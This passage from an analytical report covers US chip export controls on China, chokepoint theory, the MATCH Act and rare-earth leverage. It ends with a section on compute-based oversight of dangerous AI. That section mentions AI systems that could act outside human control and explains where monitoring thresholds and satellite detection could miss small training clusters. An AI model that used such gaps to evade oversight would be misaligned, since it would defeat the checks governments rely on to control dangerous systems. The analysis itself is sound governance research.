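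Studies of the Entity List have found effects in both directions. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), matched 182 listed Chinese firms to patent records and compared them with similar unlisted firms. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when adjusted for quality using citations. The entire loss came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms without such partners, if anything, filed more patents, and firms with large patent portfolios lost less. The main estimates cover companies listed between 2013 and 2019, so they exclude most of Huawei's response.

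The loss of American partners may explain why this result has the opposite sign to the study of the 2007 rule. That rule took away goods, which a company can try to replace with its own research. The Entity List also discouraged cooperation with the American partners who had been helping Chinese firms do that research.

Cao and colleagues and Han and colleagues both find that listed firms and the downstream firms that use their technology did worse, while the upstream firms that supply them with technology did somewhat better. Han and colleagues found that these upstream firms became more productive and more original. This fits the case of Hubble, in which Huawei suffered from the restrictions while small Chinese toolmakers gained a large customer. Han and colleagues also found that Chinese firms in fields that moved away from American technology filed more patents but earned lower profits,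 because they were paying to reinvent things that already existed.

*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares fields of technology instead of firms. In the restricted fields, American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40% relative to other fields, but Chinese applications at home did not change significantly. Chinese firms also filed fewer patents abroad, possibly because the American market became less attractive to them. By this measure, the restrictions reduced the flow of American technology to China without visibly speeding up Chinese invention.

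#### Revenue and jobs

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, studied company accounts from 2012 to 2024. They work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government. They estimate that being listed under the controls left firms with 58% less revenue, 33% fewer employees and 36% fewer assets than comparable unlisted firms. The losses grew over time, and revenue fell sooner in electronics and computing than in other industries. But the firms' solvency did not change significantly.

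These estimates come from 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list, because the others lacked usable accounts. The average firm in the sample had about 640 employees before it was listed, so the results are weak evidence about Huawei, which has more than 200,000. Albertson and colleagues could not see whether firms moved business into new companies that were not on the list, which would make the damage look larger than it was. They also required at least three years of accounts after the listing, which excludes firms that failed quickly and so makes the damage look smaller.

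The paper cites four earlier studies, from 2024 and 2025, that found research or patenting increased after a listing. Those findings are compatible with the fall in revenue, because a company can shrink and still spend a larger share of its money on research.

#### What comparisons between firms leave out

All of these studies compare listed firms with unlisted ones. If American controls lead Beijing to subsidise its whole chip industry, both groups benefit, and the comparison cancels out the effect. The claim that the controls backfired is mostly about such a national effort, so these studies could find that listing hurt every firm on the list and still miss a backfire at the level of the country.

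### Backfire in software

The backfire claim has also been made about AI models. A Brookings Institution article of January 2025, also cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, which reportedly trained on a few thousand H800 chips and adapted its methods to their slower links.

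Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, tried to measure the response to four American policy events, including the rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They counted how often developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, copied projects related to language models in the five weeks before and after each event. Weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project among developers classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American. Chinese research on efficient methods also grew faster than American research after 2022.

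The evidence for cause and effect is weak. The classification uses only the time of day when someone copied a project, so it probably counts many developers in Europe or elsewhere in Asia as Chinese. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the December rule, and that release alone could have caused a burst of copying. In any case, more efficient software would make Chinese chips more useful without increasing their number.

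### The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer

Supporters of the backfire claim often cite US restrictions on Chinese supercomputing in 2015. That February the Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List because it believed their machines contributed to work on nuclear weapons. It then refused Intel a licence to supply processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, then the world's fastest supercomputer. In June 2016 a new Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, took first place with processors designed in China. It reached 93 petaflops (93 thousand trillion operations per second) on the standard test, compared with 33.9 for Tianhe-2.

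The refusal cannot have started the project. TaihuLight debuted only 14 months after the news about Intel, too little time to design a new processor, manufacture 40,960 of them and build a working machine. Chinese engineers had been developing Sunway processors since the 2000s, and an earlier supercomputer that used them had run in Jinan since 2011. At most, the refusal gave an existing programme more money and prestige.

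TaihuLight was also less capable than its ranking suggested. Its processors' memory was slow relative to their arithmetic speed, much like that of some Huawei chips today. On a second test that depends more on memory, it reached 0.37 petaflops, or 0.3% of its theoretical peak. Tianhe-2, with its old Intel chips, ranked first on that test at 0.58 petaflops.

The upgrade of Tianhe-2, the machine Washington had targeted, came about three years late. Its operators had planned the upgrade for about 2015, but the upgraded machine did not appear in the rankings until 2018, with 61 petaflops. They had replaced its Intel accelerators with a Chinese design called Matrix-2000.

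TaihuLight kept first place until June 2018, and Sunway's designers later built a more powerful successor. Cao and colleagues note that the United States added Sunway Microelectronics and the Wuxi centre to the Entity List in 2021. But the processors never became a significant commercial product, and Chinese internet companies that needed AI chips bought Nvidia's. A supercomputer has a single state customer that can accept high costs and write its own software, whereas an AI industry needs hundreds of thousands of chips a year, at a price companies will pay, with software that ordinary programmers can use. The case is good evidence that China can replace a denied part for a prestige project, but weak evidence that it can do so at commercial scale.

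### How more effort can produce fewer chips

Both claims can be partly right, because output depends on how much effort a country makes and on how much each unit of effort achieves:

output = effort × output per unit of effort

Suppose the controls raise effort by 49%, the rise in research spending in the 2007 study, while the lack of the best machines cuts what each unit of effort achieves by 40%. Output is then 11% lower than without controls (1.49 × 0.60 ≈ 0.89). A cut of 33% would exactly offset the extra effort (1 − 1 ÷ 1.49). These numbers are only an illustration, but production data suggest that the losses are large. For example, CXMT's HBM yield is less than a third of SK Hynix's, although some of that gap is due to inexperience, which CXMT would have had without controls too.

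The effect of the controls can also change over time. A factory or lithography programme started because of them may produce nothing useful for ten years, while the loss of foreign machines reduces output immediately. The controls could therefore lower Chinese output in 2026 and raise it in 2036. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* argues from economic history that export controls have rarely stopped technology from spreading in the long run. They can still delay it for years, which may be all that a government worried about the next generation of AI wants.

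Controls on chips and controls on equipment should also have opposite effects on Chinese chipmakers. A ban on Nvidia's chips protects Huawei from its strongest competitor, as a tariff would, and guarantees it customers. A ban on EUV machines and HBM tools makes Huawei's chips worse and more expensive. Studies of the Entity List mix the two, because a listing can cut a company off from both finished chips and manufacturing equipment. Much of the public argument also mixes them, although Huang's complaint applies mainly to chip controls and the delays at SMIC and CXMT are mainly due to equipment controls.

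Chinese analysts interviewed by Tao describe the controls as both speeding up and slowing down China's chip programme. Ma Jihua expects a long halt in Nvidia's H200 shipments to speed up the move to domestic chips for running models. Xiang Ligang says China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines and expects the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last for some time.

### Evidence that would separate the claims

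Yearly figures for SMIC's output and yield on its advanced processes would help most, but SMIC does not publish them. Researchers could instead compare steps of the supply chain. If controls create rivals, Chinese suppliers should have gained market share fastest in the equipment that Washington restricted, with the gains beginning at the date of each restriction. The comparison would have to account for how hard each machine is to copy, since governments choose to restrict the hardest ones.

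A second comparison is with other industries in Made in China 2025. Chinese companies became leading producers of batteries and display panels with state support and no foreign embargo on the equipment they needed. These cases favour the claim that the controls slowed China's chip programme, because they show that Beijing can build a large industry when its companies can buy the best foreign tools. But a chip industry may be harder to build, and without the controls Chinese factories might have kept buying foreign lithography machines indefinitely.

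The most direct test would be to lift a control and see whether Chinese companies returned to foreign suppliers. Washington came close to this when it allowed H200 sales in January 2026, but Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the chips. This suggests that Beijing does not need an American ban to protect its own chip industry, which supports the claim that the controls delayed China's chip programme. But the earlier controls may have caused Beijing's distrust of American suppliers.

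## Theory: whether a second supply chain weakens or hardens chokepoint power

When Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H200, it gave up computing power to depend less on an American supplier. How this affects American power depends on the kind of power. A Chinese supply chain that needed nothing from abroad would end Washington's leverage, because Washington would have no supplies left to threaten to cut off, but China could still have far less compute than the United States.

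### Trade dependence as power

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that trade can make a country more powerful in two ways. It brings in useful goods, such as fuel or machinery, which he called the supply effect. It also gives the country power over any partner that would suffer if the trade stopped, which he called the influence effect. Denying a rival goods takes away its supply effect, while using trade as leverage relies on the influence effect.

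A country's hold over a trading partner is strong when the partner has no good substitute for that trade. Hirschman therefore thought that a small country should avoid doing too much of its trade with any one great power, and he devised an index to measure how concentrated a country's trade was. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) notes that nobody had calculated how well countries could substitute. In chipmaking, China's ability to substitute varies by step. It can do most of its own packaging and make some of its own etching machines, but it has no substitute for ASML's EUV machines.

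Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, moved the question from pairs of countries to networks. They argue that economic networks tend to develop hubs because each newcomer gains most by joining the service that everyone else already uses. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect, which corresponds to visibility) and shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, which fits leverage better than it fits a permanent ban.

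To use a hub on its territory, a government needs laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman give two examples. The United States and its European allies could monitor SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments, and cut countries off from it. American agencies could also collect huge amounts of data from internet companies, but they had no legal means to make those companies exclude other countries. This need for laws and agencies helps explain why Washington has so much influence over what the Dutch company ASML may sell. Washington can reach ASML through the foreign direct product rule, which BIS enforces.

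Farrell and Newman also expected targets to respond by isolating themselves, retaliating through the same networks or building new ones. Their example was the 2018 American ban on supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. The ban appears to have led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers.

### Why a target builds its own supply

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model this response mathematically. Their main example is payment services, but they expect the same result wherever a product improves as more people use it. Events happen in this order:

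1. Each government decides how much to tax or subsidise its companies' use of a foreign service and of a domestic alternative.
2. The dominant country, which controls the foreign service, demands a concession from each foreign company and threatens to cut it off if it refuses.
3. Each company accepts if it would still be better off than without the service.

The key relation is therefore:

largest concession = value with access − value without access

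The dominant country's power is the difference in value between its service and the alternatives. It can increase this power by making its own service more attractive or the alternatives worse. A target government wants better alternatives so that its companies can bear the consequences of refusing the dominant country's demands.

In the simplest version of the model, the dominant country demands everything that companies in other countries gain by using its service instead of a domestic one. These companies end up no better off than if they had used the domestic service from the start, and their use of the foreign service has kept the domestic one small and poor. Each target government therefore does best by subsidising the domestic service and banning the foreign one completely. When they all do this, the dominant country loses all its power, and every country is worse off than if nobody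 had been able to make threats. In the fuller version, governments also move away from the foreign service, but not necessarily completely.

AI software fits this model well. Each Chinese company that stays on Nvidia's CUDA is one fewer finding bugs in Huawei's CANN. Beijing's discouragement of H200 purchases would therefore make sense even if the chips were better and cheaper than Huawei's.

In the model, the dominant country also has a reason for restraint. If it can commit in advance to taking only a small share of the gains, the targets keep using its service, and both sides do better than after a complete split. A promise that a government can easily break would not have this effect. Washington approved H200 sales in December 2025 and restricted foreign data centres less than a year later, so Beijing has little reason to rely on US promises.

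The model's main limit here is that only one country can make threats, whereas China can threaten too. In the simple version, the dominant country also wants payments and has no interest in keeping the target weak. Leverage and denial call for opposite policies. A government that wanted leverage over Chinese AI would sell China plenty of good chips cheaply so that few companies bothered with Huawei, while one that wanted denial would refuse to sell them and accept that Huawei would gain customers.

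#### Why the last few percent matter most

Clayton and colleagues also calculate how much a cut-off would hurt. If a country loses access to some of its foreign suppliers, the cost of its foreign inputs rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

where s is the share of foreign supply that the dominant country and its allies control, and σ measures how easily buyers can switch from one supplier to another. The economists use a σ of 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, which are harder to replace.

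| Share controlled | Cost factor if switching is easy (σ = 6) | Cost factor if switching is hard (σ = 1.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.06 | 1.4 |
| 45% | 1.13 | 2.2 |
| 85% | 1.46 | 11 |
| 95% | 1.82 | 47 |

Power rises steeply as control approaches 100%, so a target that finds another source for a tenth of its supply can escape much of the threat. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) similarly argues that nobody holds a chokepoint over something a country can get by several routes, although keeping several routes open reduces efficiency. The economists did not estimate σ for lithography machines, but it must be low, since an EUV machine has no substitute.

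### Leverage and denial in numbers

Suppose that one country, the holder, controls the chokepoints and has 400 units of compute. Its rival has 100 units. Compute grows fivefold a year in both countries, which is close to the recent growth of the largest training runs. Fivefold growth is log2(5) ≈ 2.32 doublings a year, so one doubling takes about 5.2 months. If the holder can cut off a share s of the rival's compute, the rival stands to lose log2(1 ÷ (1 − s)) doublings:

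- s = 25%: log2(1 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 0.42 doublings, or about 2.1 months of growth
- s = 45%: log2(1 ÷ 0.55) ≈ 0.86 doublings, or about 4.5 months of growth

The rival's compute drops once and then grows as before, so it reaches every later level the same number of months late. The delay the holder could cause measures its leverage. The existing gap between 100 and 400 units is two doublings, or about 10.3 months, and past denial accounts for part of it.

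| The rival's situation | Its compute | Share the holder can cut off | Size of the threat | Gap to the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily dependent | 100 | 45% | 4.5 months | 10.3 months |
| Partly dependent | 100 | 25% | 2.1 months | 10.3 months |
| Self-sufficient after replacing every foreign chip | 100 | 0% | none | 10.3 months |
| Cut off when partly dependent, with nothing replaced | 75 | 0% | none | 12.5 months |

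If China becomes self-sufficient, the chokepoint holder can no longer threaten to cut off supply, and the gap stays the same. If the holder carries out the threat, the gap widens by 2.1 months, but the holder has used its leverage to deny supply and can't use it again.

The 25% case is close to China's position with rented chips, which make up about 22% of its compute by IFP's estimate. Washington can in principle end those rentals, because the chips are in other countries. Adding smuggled chips brings the share to about 42%, close to the second case, but Washington can't switch off smuggled chips already in China and can only make it harder to get more.

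The example assumes that the rival replaces none of the compute it loses, that the rest keeps growing at the same rate, and that every unit is equally useful. The last assumption probably makes the loss look too small. ChinaTalk puts rented chips at a third of the compute suitable for China's most advanced training, and losing a third would set China back about three months. Slower growth would also lengthen the delays. China's official compute count grew by 146% in the year to September 2026. At that rate, losing 25% would mean a delay of 3.8 months, and losing 45% a delay of 8 months.

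### The case that a split weakens the chokepoints

The most direct reason to expect a split to weaken the chokepoints is that it gives China substitutes. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, as cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Because power falls fastest when a target first finds an alternative, the first 25% of the market that Chinese suppliers win should weaken the chokepoints more than the next 25%.

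But a factory needs every machine in the sequence, and the average doesn't show the weakest step, which for China is lithography. If SMIC bought all its etching machines from AMEC and Naura, a ban on foreign etching machines would no longer hurt it, but a ban on foreign lithography machines would hurt as much as before until Chinese suppliers made progress in lithography too.

A split also costs the holders revenue they need to stay ahead of Chinese rivals, because chipmaking tools are expensive to develop. China accounted for 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the American firm Applied Materials and Japan's Tokyo Electron depend on China even more, Hindustan Times reports. ASML's experience suggests that this risk is manageable for now. Chinese companies bought about 40% of its equipment in 2024, a much larger share than they do now, yet ASML is still the only supplier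 of EUV machines. The American suppliers in the New York Fed study also lost revenue without cutting investment significantly. Losing the Chinese market entirely would be a harder test.

A threat also tends to lose its force once it is carried out, as the last row of the table shows. Washington can partly avoid this because new chips keep coming out. After banning Nvidia's H100 in 2022, it could still allow or block sales of the H200, and it can do the same with the Rubin chips now coming to market. It can also suspend a restriction and threaten to bring it back, as it has done with the Affiliates Rule. But offering to lift a ban gives Washington leverage only if the target wants the goods. Beijing largely declined the H200 when Washington offered it, which is the clearest sign so far that American leverage over chips has shrunk.

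Third countries may also look for ways around American control. Farrell and Newman thought real change was most likely to come from the defection of allies, who have hubs of their own or could build them more easily than adversaries could. The Netherlands and Japan supply nearly all advanced DUV lithography machines, and the formula in the previous section suggests that if either stopped cooperating, control over China's supply would fall from almost complete to partial.

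The Dutch government has objected strongly to American plans for further controls, telling Politico that their reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Netherlands is still far from defecting, since it already restricts sales of ASML's best machines to China. It is defending both the income of its largest technology company and its right to set the rules. Countries that buy AI chips have even fewer options. The five that came under American licence requirements in November 2026 may want another supplier, but Huawei cannot yet meet demand in China.

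### The case that a split hardens them

An independent second supply chain might still fall further behind every year. In the example, suppose the rival's chipmakers can expand its compute only fourfold a year while the holder's grows fivefold. After one year the rival has 20% less compute than it would have had with fivefold growth, a delay of about 1.7 months. After three years the delay is about 5 months. The holder would get this result without having to threaten anyone. Epoch AI's projections suggest the gap could at least stay very wide, since Huawei would make only about 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028 if it relied on Chinese HBM alone.

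The best reply to this argument is that relative compute may not be what matters. A country that can run good models for its companies and armed forces might not care that its rival has ten times as much compute. The gap in inference is also narrower than the gap in training, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the best American models despite having much less compute. This reply is weaker if the most advanced training runs bring decisive advantages, and nobody knows yet whether they will.

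#### The MATCH Act and control over machines

As China makes more of its own AI chips, the holders' power moves to the machines that make them. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would use that power much more fully. Members of both parties introduced it in both houses of the US Congress on 2 April 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, describes how the Senate version would work:

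1. The US government would have 150 days to persuade allies to adopt comparable controls, with a possible extension of up to 90 days.
2. If diplomacy failed and more delay would materially undermine national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain equipment from foreign manufacturers itself.
3. Companies would also need licences to repair machines, update their software or provide other technical services at designated Chinese facilities. Officials would have a policy of refusing these licences.

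The bill covers more types of DUV machine than the existing Dutch and American rules. Its sponsors single out Huawei, SMIC and the memory maker YMTC. IO+ reports that FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, considers DUV lithography the easiest part of China's AI supply chain to control.

The ban on servicing would be the larger change, because it would give Washington power over machines that China already owns. A chip works for years without its manufacturer's help, but a lithography machine needs spare parts, software updates and engineers. By one estimate in Hindustan Times, Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC uses some of them to make the Ascend 950, so much of the compute that counts as domestic still depends on foreign companies' willingness to maintain the machines. A servicing ban would not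 remove any chips already in use, but it would slow the growth of China's supply, and the delay would increase every year.

The bill deals with governments before companies. In a separate paper of June 2026, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger compare pressing governments with pressing companies directly. A company weighs only its own costs, so the dominant country can often get a valuable concession from it with little pressure. The dominant country loses some of this advantage when it presses a government, but that government can influence companies that the dominant country can't easily reach itself. ASML's machines contain American technology, so Washington could reach the company without Dutch help, which strengthens its negotiators' position. Pressing ASML directly would also be the kind of pressure that Farrell and Newman expected to drive allies away.

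Critics expect the machine controls to backfire the same way as the chip controls. If ASML stopped servicing its machines, Chinese firms would have less reason to keep them intact. Lithos Graphein, the pseudonym of a lithography veteran, told Hindustan Times that the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, whose company stands to lose up to $9 billion in Chinese sales, also argues that the bill would speed up Chinese competition.

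It is doubtful that Chinese engineers could quickly learn to build such machines by dismantling them. Chinese factories have owned ASML's machines for years, and China has still not put a comparable one into volume production. The critics' argument about collateral damage is stronger. China uses the same types of machine to make about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which cars and household electronics use in huge numbers. A ban broad enough to hold back the Ascend would also limit the expansion of this production.

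Hindustan Times also reports evidence that the current controls are working. People in the industry estimate that about 40% of the chips from SMIC's advanced processes are usable, compared with the usual 80%. Bernstein's David Dai says Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have, but Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could reach one denser process with great effort. If Dai is right, the main effect of new sales controls would be to stop SMIC from making up for low yields with more machines.

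In early December 2026, Congress was about to decide whether to add the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was trying to stop it. Threatening to pass the act may be more useful to Washington than passing it. Washington can offer Beijing something in exchange for concessions while servicing continues, but once officials refuse every licence, it has only the power to deny.

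### China's own chokepoints

China controls the supply of several minerals that Western manufacturers need. It mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91% of them, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Rare earths are metals with unusual magnetic and optical properties. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles keep their strength when hot. Beijing has used its control over these minerals in steps.

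| Date | What Beijing did | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Required licences for exports of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| October 2025 | Extended controls to five more rare earths, some processing technology and some battery materials, and to foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
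| 2026 | Issued decrees to punish foreign firms that abandon contracts because of another country's sanctions | Adopted |

China's October 2025 rare-earth rules resembled the American foreign direct product rule in claiming authority over products made in other countries. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a post on a small blog that draws on S&P Global, notes that China had never done this with rare earths. Here the target of a chokepoint used the holder's method against it, as Farrell and Newman predicted.

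The two governments reached a truce in 2025. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in late October, and the next month China suspended its October rules for a year while Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule. Earlier that year Washington had also dropped its new restrictions on chip design software as part of a deal over rare earths. Mineral controls helped Beijing stop both American measures, but Beijing did not get the relaxation of memory controls it had asked for, and the ban on EUV machines stayed in place. A week after Beijing extended its suspension in November 2026, Washington published the rule on foreign data centres anyway. Beijing's leverage seems strong enough to limit some new American measures but too weak to remove the most important existing ones.

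The truce is partial. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that Beijing had extended only the pause on measures aimed at the United States. Its general licensing rules and its ban on exports to American military users remain. American officials complain that China has not delivered all the minerals it promised.

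China's power over minerals has the same weakness as American power over chips, because using it encourages others to find new suppliers. By the cost formula of Clayton and colleagues, with a σ of 6, losing a supplier that controls 91% of the market would raise costs by about 62%. If buyers first brought that share down to 75%, the rise would be about 32%. A new supply would be expensive and take years to build, but the engineering is less of an obstacle than lithography is for China, because refining rare earths is better understood than building EUV machines. American producers led the rare earth industry until the 1980s.

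### Whether mutual dependence steadies relations

Liberal scholars of international relations have long argued that mutual dependence makes conflict less likely. Joseph Nye wrote that countries with entangled economies hesitate to attack because they would damage themselves. Farrell and Newman replied that the dependence is usually lopsided, so the side that controls the hubs can pressure the other with little harm to itself. In 2025 the United States and China could each hurt the other badly, and both backed down, which supports Nye.

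*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models bargaining of this kind. When one country tries to force a concession by stopping trade, both governments come under political pressure from shortages and lost sales. If they then split the gains from a settlement equally, the result is:

concession = ½ × (pressure on the target − pressure on the coercer)

In the model, if a chip cut-off puts pressure of 6 on China, and China's retaliation with minerals puts 4 on the United States, China concedes 1. If Huawei's progress reduces the pressure on China to 4, the United States gains nothing by cutting off chips. The model includes a public norm against giving in, which lets a government tolerate some shortages before it feels any pressure. A country whose citizens accept hardship for national reasons therefore concedes less than its trade figures suggest.

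By this formula, each government improves its position by reducing its own dependence, whatever the other does. China builds its own chips, and the United States looks for rare earths outside China. If both succeed, neither can gain much by threatening the other, but neither loses much from a complete break either, so the restraint that Nye described would disappear.

The transition to a second supply chain may be more dangerous than the end result. Dependence makes a government cautious if it expects trade to continue, but can make it reckless if it expects to be cut off. Japan was importing most of its oil from the United States when Washington froze its assets in July 1941, which in effect stopped the oil. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December as its reserves ran down. Compute is a less urgent need than oil, since chips keep working after the supply stops, but a country losing a race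 for advanced AI might still feel some of the same pressure to act early.

This concern applies to Taiwan. While Chinese companies could buy TSMC's best chips, a war that destroyed its factories would have hurt China as well as the United States. American controls mean that China would already suffer much less from the loss of those factories, and a full domestic supply would remove most of the remaining harm, while Nvidia would still depend on Taiwan. Chips are only one of many considerations in a decision about war, and nobody outside Beijing knows how much weight they have. The shorter-term danger is clearer, because China's two suspensions of mineral controls and the American suspension of the Affiliates Rule all end in January 2027. If Congress passes the MATCH Act before then, ASML might be unable to obey American law without breaking Chinese law, and Beijing would have to decide whether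 to let its own suspensions lapse.

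## Governance studies: whether dangerous AI can still be overseen with two supply chains

A government may want to know where the world's AI chips are even if it doesn't want to hold back a rival. Some researchers fear that future AI systems could help people make biological weapons, carry out large-scale cyberattacks or act outside human control. To check or stop the training of such a system, a government needs something it can measure, and many researchers have proposed compute. Most of their proposals rely on a single supply chain whose key steps are in the United States and allied countries.

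### Why researchers chose compute

A developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute to build an AI model. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern, for four reasons:

- Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.
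- It is excludable. A seller can refuse to supply a chip, whereas anyone who has a copy of a program or dataset can pass it on.
- It is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and multiply by their speed.
- Its supply is concentrated, because very few companies can make the chips or the machines behind them.

They compare chips to uranium, a physical material that can end up in power stations or weapons.

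Compute oversight focuses on training because a finished model is much harder to control. A model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a few. Anyone who has its weights can copy them, and many Chinese developers publish theirs. Training is therefore the last stage at which a developer needs enough hardware to attract attention.

Governments have used training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Thresholds proposed for international agreements range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

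A second supply chain would mainly end the concentration of chip supply in countries that cooperate with Washington. It would also make compute less excludable, since no foreign government could refuse China a chip that China makes itself. Chinese data centres would still use a lot of electricity, and their chips would still have measurable speeds, but inspectors would need Beijing's permission to count them. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that restricting China's access to chips strengthens its incentive to build a separate supply chain, which could reduce "the ability to govern AI using compute".

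### A small share can be a large amount

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and developers might use 30% of that speed in training. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one H100 therefore does:

10^15 × 0.3 × 8.64 million ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 operations

Using a production model, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100e. Those chips could do about 2.3 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, more than four times the 5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI estimates went into training Grok 4, a leading 2025 model from the American company xAI.

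No developer will get all of these chips, and many of them will run finished models rather than train new ones. But the calculation shows why someone worried about dangerous AI should take little reassurance from Huawei's output being less than 4% of Nvidia's. That comparison matters in a race between two countries, but oversight depends on whether there are enough unmonitored chips to train a dangerous model.

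The number of chips needed depends on the threshold. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a full treaty with a very low threshold. MIRI is a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The researchers set the ban this low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

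About 390 H100e running for 100 days would break the ban (10^24 ÷ (2.6 × 10^21)), equivalent to roughly 760 Ascend 950s or 490 of the older 910Cs. A single CloudMatrix 384 would reach the limit in about 130 days, and Huawei says more than 1,000 systems built with the 910C are already deployed. The unstable chips and slow links that reportedly caused DeepSeek's attempt to train R2 to fail would be a smaller obstacle at this scale, since Huawei reports completing a run on 8,192 Ascends.

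Larger sites are also easier for outsiders to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100e, but may miss smaller ones. The table applies the paper's ratio of about 1 kilowatt per H100e to four amounts of training compute.

| Training compute | Where the figure comes from | H100e needed for 100 days | Share of Huawei's 2026 output | Power |
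|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | 390 | 0.04% | 0.4 MW |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 3,900 | 0.4% | 4 MW |
| 10^26 | American order of 2023, since revoked | 39,000 | 4.4% | 39 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 | 190,000 | 22% | 190 MW |

A run of 10^26 operations would need a site that satellites can find, whoever made its chips. Even spread over a whole year, the run would need about 10,600 H100e, slightly above the limit. Chinese chips make concealment harder, because CloudMatrix uses more than twice as much electricity per calculation as Nvidia's comparable system. But the site for a 10^24 run would be one building among thousands. A second supply chain is therefore a much bigger problem for a treaty that bans small runs than for a rule about the largest ones.

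The right threshold depends on whether only the most capable models are dangerous or whether any model above a fixed level of ability is. Sastry and colleagues note that a given ability gets cheaper to reach every year, but that the few developers with the most compute should continue to produce the most capable models, as long as larger training runs keep bringing gains. If only the most capable models are dangerous, governments can raise the threshold as the frontier moves and ignore small clusters. If danger begins at a fixed level, they have to lower the threshold every year.

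The cluster size at which monitoring begins would have to fall quickly. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed for a given ability drops threefold a year. At that rate, a developer who needs 390 H100e to train a certain model today would need 130 after one year, 43 after two and 14 after three. Clusters of up to 16 H100e are exempt from monitoring under their treaty, so after three years the developer could train the model on an exempt cluster. The run would still need approval, because it would take about 3.7 × 10^22 operations, but inspectors would have little chance of noticing it. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient, though that ban may be harder to enforce than one on large clusters.

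### How governments could lose the option of restraint

Most governments do not want to halt AI development today. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether they could still do so if they changed their minds. He lists 15 developments that could close off the option, shows which ones would cause or worsen others, and gives his own judgement of how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett also co-wrote the MIRI treaty with three others, so the two works are not independent.

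The table gives five of his ratings. The last column applies them to the split between China and the US-allied suppliers.

| Development | How hard to reverse, according to Barnett | Effect of a second supply chain |
|---|---|---|
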